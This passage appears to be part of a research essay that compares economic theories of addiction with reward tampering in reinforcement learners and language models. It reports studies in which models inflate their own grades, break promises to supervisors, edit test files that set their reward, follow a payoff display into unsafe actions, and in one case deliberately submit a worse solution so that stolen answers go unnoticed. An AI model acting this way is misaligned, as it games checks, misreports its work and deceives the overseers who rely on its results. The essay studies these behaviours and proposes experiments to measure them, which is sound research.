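A present-biased agent breaks its plans, but at each moment it still picks the option it likes best. Some addicts, however, say they are making a mistake even as they take the drug. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, argue that rational addiction, temptation, present bias and projection bias fail to explain this, because in each of those theories people do what they prefer at the time. They also point to how often resolutions fail. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months.

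### Cues that switch off the calculation

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person decides in one of two modes. In the cold mode he considers every option and forecasts the consequences correctly. In the hot mode he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. Cues he associates with past use, such as a smell or a place, can trigger the hot mode, and they are more likely to do so the more he has used the drug. His preferences are the same in both modes, and he discounts at a constant rate.

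Each period begins in the cold mode, when he chooses how far to expose himself to cues. He can go to a party, stay at home, or enter a clinic where he can't get the drug. If he plans to abstain without entering a clinic, his prospects are worth

u + p·b + γ[(1 − p)·V(less addicted) + p·V(more addicted)]

where u is the payoff from abstaining, b is the extra pleasure of a dose, p is the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode, and V is the value of entering the next period in a given state. Staying at home lowers p, but it also lowers u. The best plan depends on how much another dose would damage his future. If the damage is slight he plans to use the drug, if it is severe he enters the clinic, and in between he tries to abstain.

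Suppose the agent in the running example has γ = 0.9 and has tampered before, so that in every period a cue has a 50% chance of making it tamper. Its best plan is still to work whenever it can choose. Its prospects are worth 86.25 when it is fresh and 78.75 when it is habituated, compared with 100 for an agent that has never tampered. When the agent is fresh, working is worth 87.6 and tampering is worth 84.9. The agent would rank these options correctly if it compared them, but the cue makes it tamper without comparing them.

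This agent is time-consistent and forecasts correctly, yet when habituated it would give up as much as 13.25 for a lock that made it work from now on, because working from now on is worth 92. It wants the lock to start at once, whereas the sophisticated present-biased agent wanted to tamper one last time first. A fee of 1 was enough to stop a present-biased agent in the earlier example, but here it leaves the cue-driven tampering unchanged, and the agent loses about 5 in total. Bernheim and Rangel accordingly find that banning a drug can be better than taxing it, and that in some circumstances the best policy is to subsidise it.

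Their model also doesn't require the drug to become more attractive with use, unlike Becker and Murphy's. Cues could make the agent tamper even if tampering gave it a reward of only 5 once it was habituated, in which case tampering would not count as addictive in Becker and Murphy's sense. This fits the many addicts who keep using a drug after most of the pleasure has gone.

Some evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that cues influence choices. Veterans who came home from Vietnam addicted to heroin or opium relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, which Bernheim and Rangel attribute to a lack of familiar cues at home. Becker and Murphy's explanation, that the stress of war had ended, also fits. In experiments by Walter Mischel, children who could have one sweet now or two later waited significantly longer if the experimenter covered the sweet. Covering it left their options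 the same but probably changed what they thought about.

The hot mode is probably too extreme. Bernheim and Rangel report that disulfiram, which makes drinkers ill if they have alcohol, reduces relapses. The drug could hardly deter someone in the hot mode, who drinks regardless of the consequences, though it might persuade him to avoid bars beforehand. The published version of their theory, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), assumes that addicts understand and manage their susceptibilities. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, look for a middle position. They accept that people can do little to control the brain's dopamine system directly, but argue that people may still be able to control its influence on what they do.

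In the milder model of Pennesi (2020), *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, weight shifts gradually from a person's cold preferences to his hot ones as the cue gets stronger, so a large enough incentive can outweigh a moderate cue. In the special case where the weight on hot preferences jumps from zero to one, the model is much like Bernheim and Rangel's.

### Cues that change what a dose is worth

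Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001) also gives cues a central role but keeps the rational planner. If a person repeatedly consumes something when a cue is present, the cue comes to raise the value of consuming more of it. As Pennesi describes the model, each cue has its own habit, which affects the person only when that cue appears.

Suppose a maintenance terminal is open in half of all periods, at random, and the agent has so far tampered only while it was open. The agent is therefore habituated when the terminal is open and fresh when it is closed, and what it does in one condition doesn't affect its habit in the other. With γ at 0.75, the agent tampers whenever the terminal is open and works whenever it is closed.

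In the original example, a habituated agent with this discount factor would quit. Here the reward for quitting comes only when the terminal is next open, which may be several periods away. This makes the effective discount factor 0.375 + 0.375² + 0.375³ + … = 0.6, at which a fresh agent works but a habituated one continues.

The agent planned all along to tamper whenever the terminal was open, so it is following its plan when it does. An observer who sees it work well and then suddenly lapse might put this down to present bias. The agent would give something up to keep the terminal closed, since it gets 10 in periods when the terminal is closed and only 7 when it is open. It would not give anything up for a lock that blocked tampering while the terminal was open.

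Pennesi objects that Laibson's model doesn't explain what happens the first time a cue appears, before any habit exists. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, doubts that conditioning alone can produce sudden surges of appetite when a cue makes the reward neither likelier nor closer. He thinks people's predictions about their own behaviour can reinforce themselves and amplify the appetite, and that this probably requires hyperbolic discounting, a form of time-inconsistency. If he is right, cues and hyperbolic discounting are not really rival explanations.

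### A learning error that never corrects itself

*Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) attributes addiction to a fault in how the brain learns what things are worth. It starts from temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns the value of each situation from the gap between the expected and actual outcomes. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. You become more willing to use the machine if it gives you two cans for the price of one, and less willing if it gives you nothing. Once it gives you exactly what you expect, you still enjoy the drink but have nothing more to learn.

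Suppose the learner moves from one situation to the next after a delay d and receives reward R. It computes an error and uses it to correct its estimate V:

error = γᵈ·[R + V(next)] − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + η·error

The learning rate, η, sets how far each error moves the estimate. When the estimate is right, the error is zero and learning stops. Dopamine cells seem to signal this error, since they fire at a surprising reward but not at one the animal has predicted. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish adds a surge, written here as D, that no prediction can cancel:

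error = max{γᵈ·[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

The error now never falls below D, so each dose raises the estimate further.

For example, suppose tampering gives a reward of 7 and a surge of 1, work gives a reward of 10, and η is 0.1, ignoring discounting and later periods. Without the surge, the estimate for tampering would settle at 7. With the surge, it passes 7 after 20 doses and then grows by 0.1 per dose, passing the 10 from work after 50 doses and reaching 20 after 150. Redish's learner chooses options in proportion to their estimated values, so after 150 doses it tampers about two-thirds of the time, even though the reward for tampering has never exceeded 7.

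Impatience isn't essential to this. Redish's simulated learner discounts hyperbolically, but he attributes the addiction to the surge. The learner overestimates what tampering is worth, and its error grows with experience, whereas a naive present-biased agent values tampering correctly but mispredicts when it will stop. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's addict in the hot mode, the learner still compares its options, so it can choose an alternative if the reward is large enough.

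Redish predicts that drug use becomes less sensitive to price with experience, whereas in his reading of rational addiction it responds to price much as other consumption does. He also predicts that an experienced user has two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug, and cites an experiment that found both in rats trained with cocaine. But he thinks it highly unlikely that the estimates really grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, they stayed finite and the simulations otherwise behaved similarly.

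Rats may value cocaine less than their frantic lever-pressing suggests. In one experiment in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, 23 rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the drug's stimulant effect to wear off. The wait lowered the most they would work for a dose of cocaine to about the level for sweetened water, but didn't change how hard they would work for sweetened water. The stimulant effect may therefore explain some of the lever-pressing. This doesn't refute Redish, whose model allows other rewards to compete, but it makes effort a poor measure of learned value.

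### Learned policies in machines

A trained machine can also act against the best plan, even without a surge. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Many learners repeat what has worked without ever predicting the consequences of their actions.

In the running example, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, such a learner starts with all its estimates at zero, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and happens to tamper first. Once habituated, it tampers again and gets a reward of 7. Its estimate for continuing climbs towards 70, while its estimate for quitting stays at zero because it has never tried quitting. A planner would know that quitting is worth 92. If the learner worked once by accident, its estimate for quitting would rise only to about 0.3, and it would then tamper again because it has never tried working while fresh.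 Enough exploration would correct these estimates, but real training has limited time.

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir made an early attempt to study such failures in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used Snake, a game that ends when the snake runs into a wall or itself. Eating a seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one cell. They added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward and lengthened the snake by u cells. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation.

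They call behaviour addictive if the agent prefers the drug even though eating it leads to a worse future. From this they derive a condition that should guarantee addiction on a board of n by n cells with a snake of initial length L₀:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The right-hand side is the number of seeds needed to fill the board. k must also be less than u, so that the drug gives less reward than seeds for each cell of growth.

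Their third experiment, with k at 6 and u at 8, doesn't meet the first condition, though they say it meets both. With γ at 0.9, the left-hand side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, while the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60. To satisfy the condition, k would have to exceed 55, meaning the drug would have to lengthen the snake by more than 55 cells on a board with only 60 free. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so addiction could still occur, but the experiment doesn't test the theory.

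The results are also weak evidence of addiction. Agents trained with rewarding drugs scored lower than agents for which the drug did nothing. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference was not significant. The paper suggests that more exploration could fix the problem.

The agents may even have been following a good plan for their discount factor. Two random cells on this board are about five moves apart. With γ at 0.9, a snake that ate a seed now and another every five moves forever would earn about 49 in discounted reward. Eating one drug earns 120 immediately, so a planner with that discount factor would eat it even if the game ended right after. The study also used ordinary Q-learning without Redish's surge, and its drug was part of the game, so eating it did not tamper with the reward process.

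### A learner that misses the best plan

Metoyer provides a much better test, using the agent described earlier that earns reward by relieving its needs and can reset them with a button. The agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode from relief and up to about 1 more from solving the puzzle, so its best plan is to press the button once or twice and still solve the puzzle.

The needs are meant to help the agent solve the puzzles, because seeing something new, picking up an object and opening a door each relieve a need and are also steps towards the solution. In the first puzzle, DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solved if the agent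 succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end.

| Puzzle | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents with both the needs and the button did worse than agents with neither. In the DoorKey setting where Metoyer could compare all three conditions, agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle did so in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

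These agents don't look like compulsive users. Their choices among the seven actions stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they pressed the button less often than chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the maximum relief but less than half the available total reward, which training was supposed to maximise.

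All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, usually early, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it reliably. Metoyer had expected more of them to learn the task and then lose it. The comparison with addiction is loose here, because most of these agents never had a working habit for the button to replace.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75. It would then have little relief left to gain, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

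Charging for the button solved the problem. In one DoorKey setting, Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every press.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best plan is not to press the button when the charge exceeds about 0.011. The learning agents changed their behaviour between charges of 0.01 and 0.1. The change may have come near 0.011, but Metoyer tested no charge in between. At 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still averaged at least one press per episode, and learning was slower than without the button.

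Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training, and 9 of the 23 failed. One of the failed predictions was that a charge of 0.1 would be too small. Metoyer had expected about 3 runs in 20 to solve the puzzle with that charge.

Several other failures involved "farming", in which agents without a button repeatedly picked up and dropped the key to relieve one need. When needs grew quickly, up to 18 of 20 DoorKey agents did this, although their other needs went unmet and their total reward was negative. Metoyer predicted that farming would depend on a formula combining the growth of needs, the discount factor and the size of the reward, but it didn't. Farming also failed to persist in KeyCorridor, where Metoyer had expected it to.

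The experiments cover two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter a great deal for agents that act almost randomly. The button was always within reach, and pressing it usually carried no penalty. The comparison with the best plan covers 200 layouts of each puzzle and assumes that the agent sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area around them. This limited view could explain part of the gap, though it didn't stop them from solving the puzzles when there was no button.

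### What the planner model leaves out

A designer who analysed Metoyer's puzzles as a planning problem might well have left the button in, because the best plan gains so little from it. The designer would have assessed the reward correctly but mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

It is also risky to infer what a trained agent wants from what it does. Economists infer a smoker's patience from his purchases by assuming that he is solving a particular optimization problem. Someone who applied this method to Metoyer's agents would conclude that they valued relief more than solving the puzzle, even though their reward favoured solving it. Changing the discount factor may not reduce farming much. In one set of farming runs, Metoyer lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 and predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would farm. Seven did, the same number as at 0.99.

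A planner can respond to a charge as soon as someone announces it, whereas Metoyer's agents experienced the charge throughout training, which changed what they learned. The experiments don't show whether the same charge would work on an agent that had already been trained, and an agent that repeats a learned policy might ignore it. Removing the button before training is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent weighing the charge correctly.

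The planner model is still useful for predicting what better learning would lead to. An agent that learned better would tamper less and solve the task in Metoyer's puzzles, but it would be more likely to tamper in the *AIXIjs* grid, where one tile gives enormous rewards forever. A weak learner that leaves its reward alone in that grid may not have found the tile.

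## Reward tampering in language models

A trained system might also leave its reward alone because reward isn't its goal. The economic models assume an agent that pursues its own satisfaction, but we can't assume this of a language model.

### Does training make a system want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce systems whose main aim is reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, its training hasn't made it want the button pressed.

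Foresight even gives this robot a reason to avoid the button. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing, and that it would eventually stop putting rubbish away. Like the realistic agent, it judges that future by what it cares about now.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the most reward, but only if it explores enough. Turner points out that if they applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. Real learners don't explore that thoroughly, so the theorems don't settle whether they would tamper with their reward. He thinks people usually avoid wireheading because they already care about other things. He therefore advises keeping the reward button away from a system until it can predict the effects of pressing it, since an accidental press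 early in training would make another more likely.

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a policy of choosing whatever will bring reward tends to outperform one of trying to do the task, so training should come to favour it. The two do equally well only if reward matches the task perfectly. Suppose a grader rewards good work on 95% of tasks and something else on the other 5%. A model that aims at good work then gets the reward 95% of the time, while one that aims to please the grader can get it every time.

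Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that training might make a system care about the task first. If the system understood its situation well enough, it might then avoid exploring actions that would change its aims. But he would limit Turner's claim to saying that such a system won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

Unlike the robot, language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore reason about a grader from the start, and training can strengthen this reasoning whenever it increases reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse this case. He did propose a useful test of whether a system reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

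Early evidence seemed to favour him. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found that language models rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of trials.

### Models that grade themselves

Tampering is much more common when a model can set its own reward directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting prove that tampering beats honest work at any discount factor if tampering always gives the maximum reward, honest work always gives less, and tampering always remains available.

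If the maximum reward in each period is 1 and honest work earns at most r, an agent that works honestly for one period instead of tampering loses at least 1 − r. It can't make up the loss later, because steady tampering already earns the maximum in every period. Foresight doesn't deter tampering under these conditions, because tampering neither habituates the agent nor gets it switched off.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news stories in one sentence. In two versions of the training, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1. This grade was the reward in one version, while in the other the reward came from an outside measure and the grade had no effect.

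Self-grades on summaries exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. When self-grades determined the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, but its summaries scored only about 0.05 on the outside measure. They scored 0.20 when the outside measure determined the reward. Self-grades on film reviews exceeded the outside measure by much less, about 0.20.

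Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference, so even a good summary can score low. But this doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger when the grades set the reward.

These results are consistent with a learned habit. The training method makes whatever earned reward more likely, so a model that happened to give itself a high grade would become more likely to do it again, without needing to predict anything. It also gave up nothing by tampering, since it could write a good summary and still award itself full marks. Mistral did something similar in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of answers right. Llama's summaries may have got worse because nothing rewarded good ones any more. The economic models concern a harder choice, in which the agent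 has to give something up to tamper.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can habitually give high grades without any interest in what a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for such an interest by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automated grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows whose preference has more influence.

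The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions can recognise the test and do what it thinks the evaluators want. They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

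They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
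|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise about as often before it was given any documents. The larger change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which led it to keep the promise most of the time.

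A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern, as did the average of 14 tests of harmless preferences about coding style. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that later versions were just more responsive to everyone they had read about. But the results come from a single training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the growth was less clear on some of those tasks.

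Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files that determined their reward, which is a form of reward tampering. When the grader and another party disagreed about whether to write lists with a loop or in a more compact form, the grader's preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points before the model had learned to tamper and 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so training that rewarded one method of tampering seems to have made the models more inclined to please graders in general.

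This is the best evidence here of something like wanting the reward signal. It also resembles the economists' price tests, because the experimenters changed what a model expected would be rewarded and watched its behaviour. But the grader was supposed to score the action the model was choosing, so an agent with a γ of 0, which cares only about the present period, would respond in the same way.

A model might also please its grader to serve a later goal, such as avoiding changes to its other aims. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too, so their measure doesn't distinguish wanting the reward signal itself from using it as a means to something else. They cite one case where a model did consider later effects, at least within a single task. According to a report on Claude Mythos by its developer, Anthropic, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately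 submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This is evidence of foresight, but that foresight made the cheating harder to detect rather than preventing it.

### When models chase a visible payoff

*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) uses the phrase "reward-channel addiction" for models that come to depend on a display of their own payoff. Che and Wu trained language models in MoneyWorld, a sandbox of simulated tasks where a dashboard can show what earns reward. Models trained with the display put the displayed payoff ahead of the real task, even in kinds of work they hadn't trained on. When the experimenters rewrote the display, these models followed the new version. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

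The dependence also spread to safety decisions. Although the money tasks had no safety content, a model trained on them took an unsafe action whenever the dashboard showed a payoff for it, and otherwise always took the safe one. It returned to the safe action when the experimenters hid the dashboard. Che and Wu found this in models of several sizes and families.

An AI-generated podcast about the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), which may contain errors, says that models came to depend on the dashboard only if they needed it to find out which actions were rewarded. In the setup where they needed it, the reward was about 14 for the action named on the dashboard, about 4 for honest work, and less than 3 on average for guessing among the other options. Nearly all the trained model's choices followed the dashboard. When the model received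 feedback only on the action it took, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, about 77–83% of its choices on new non-safety tasks followed the dashboard. Hiding the dashboard stopped the unsafe choices, but they returned when it reappeared.

This only loosely resembles a former addict relapsing at a familiar cue. In the economic models, a cue matters because of past use. Here the dashboard also shows the model which action pays, so a planner that wanted money and had no habit would follow it too. Experimenters could distinguish planning from habit by convincing the model that the displayed payoffs were no longer real. A planner would stop following the dashboard at once, whereas a learned habit might continue. The podcast also describes each episode as a single decision, so the model has no later period to weigh.

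Tampering may also lead to wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit real coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors. Measures that reduced this misbehaviour included preventing the exploitation and adding varied safety training. The finding is about what else a model learns when it learns to exploit its environment, and doesn't address whether the model foresaw the change.

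### What "addiction" means in these studies

Researchers have also given models something closer to a drug. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, describes "euphorics", inputs optimised so that a model prefers them as strongly as possible. The images look like coloured noise to people. The Center for AI Safety says euphorics can cause addiction-like behaviour, with strong and repeated drug-seeking.

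*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes how the researchers tested this by having a model choose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to poor natural images and one to images the model strongly disliked. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds, then chose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

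These figures show a persistent preference, but not necessarily an addiction. In Becker and Murphy's sense, a model is addicted only if seeing more of the images makes it want the next one more. A rising share of euphoric choices wouldn't establish this, because the share could also rise as the model learns which option is which.

The images also seem to have a limited effect when they compete with something else. Offering them as a reward for complying with unsafe requests raised compliance, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5. A strongly addicted model should be willing to give up more than that to get them.

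Other researchers look for different features of human addiction. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) looks for signs such as chasing losses in slot-machine games. Chasing losses is a recognised sign of problem gambling, but a model could do it because it misjudges the odds, without any growing habit. In all this work, "addiction" mostly means that a model keeps choosing something, sometimes to the detriment of its task. Researchers have rarely measured whether repeated use weakens the effect, whether stopping makes other activities worse, or whether a model would give something up to restrict itself.

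### An experiment that could tell

A better experiment would offer a model a change to its own reward and tell it the consequences in advance. Suppose a model that was trained with points as its reward now earns points for a long series of tasks. Each task earns 10 points. At any time, the model can permanently switch to a tool that gives it points without doing the work. The tool gives 14 points per period for the first k periods and 7 per period after that. The series has a small, known chance of ending after each period, so the model can't time its switch to a known end.

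Switching gains the model 4 points in each of the first k periods and loses it 3 in every period after that. If the model wants points and plans consistently, it should switch if

4(1 − γᵏ) > 3γᵏ, or γᵏ < 4/7

Here γ also includes the chance that the series continues, since points after the end are worth nothing.

| When the payment falls to 7 | Planner switches if γ is below |
|---|---|
| After 1 period | 0.57 |
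| After 5 periods | 0.89 |
| After 20 periods | 0.97 |
| Never | 1 (always switches) |

Experimenters could estimate the model's patience by varying the delay. A model that refuses when the drop comes after 5 periods but switches when it comes after 20 has a γ between 0.89 and 0.97. In the last row, there is no tolerance. If a model still refuses, the prospect of habituation can't be the reason. Its goal may be to do the task, or it may have learned to avoid such tools.

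If a model switches in every row, it might be very impatient or might be repeating a learned habit. To find out which, the experimenters could tell the model that the tool will now give a reward of 9 from the start. A planner with any γ should refuse the tool, because work gives 10. A model acting from habit might keep using the tool until it had received the lower reward often enough.

They should also warn some models about the later drop and let others discover it. If both groups are equally likely to switch at the start, the warning had no effect, whatever scores the models predict. People in the smartphone experiment predicted their habits well but hardly acted on those predictions.

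In another version, the tool would change what future training rewards, so the model would come to neglect its present task but earn more points. A model that cares about points should accept the change if the gain is large enough, while one that judges the future by its present aims should refuse, as Turner expects his robot to do. This test would distinguish hedonistic from realistic agents more directly than asking whether a model likes reward.

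The game's rules set the fall from 14 to 7, so the game can test how a model plans for tolerance but not whether tampering changes the model. To test that, experimenters could randomly assign models to use the tool for one, ten or fifty periods, then offer them all the same choice with the same known payoffs. If models with more past use were more likely to tamper again, that would be evidence of adjacent complementarity. If they then did worse on ordinary tasks when the tool was gone, and recovered over time, that would resemble withdrawal. The experimenters should run the experiment both with the model's weights fixed, so that any habit can exist only in the record of the conversation, and with training continuing between periods.

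Researchers could test for commitment using the payoffs of the running example, where the model can quit. They would let a habituated model give up 1 point for a lock that forces it to work from the next period on. A model that behaved like the sophisticated agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5 would accept, while a time-consistent or naive model would refuse. A model that tampered against its plan because of cues would prefer the lock to start at once.

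A model might also buy the lock because safety training taught it that doing so looks responsible, much as some of the drivers in Chennai may have wanted to please the researchers. Experimenters could test for this by also offering a lock on a harmless tool at the same price. A model that buys both probably isn't buying the first to prevent its own future tampering.

Experimenters could also teach a model the payoffs through training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders' preferences, so that the offer looks less like a test. But those models didn't always recall the documents while working, even when they could answer direct questions about them. Experimenters would therefore need to check that a model had recalled the later drop in payoffs before concluding that it ignored the future.
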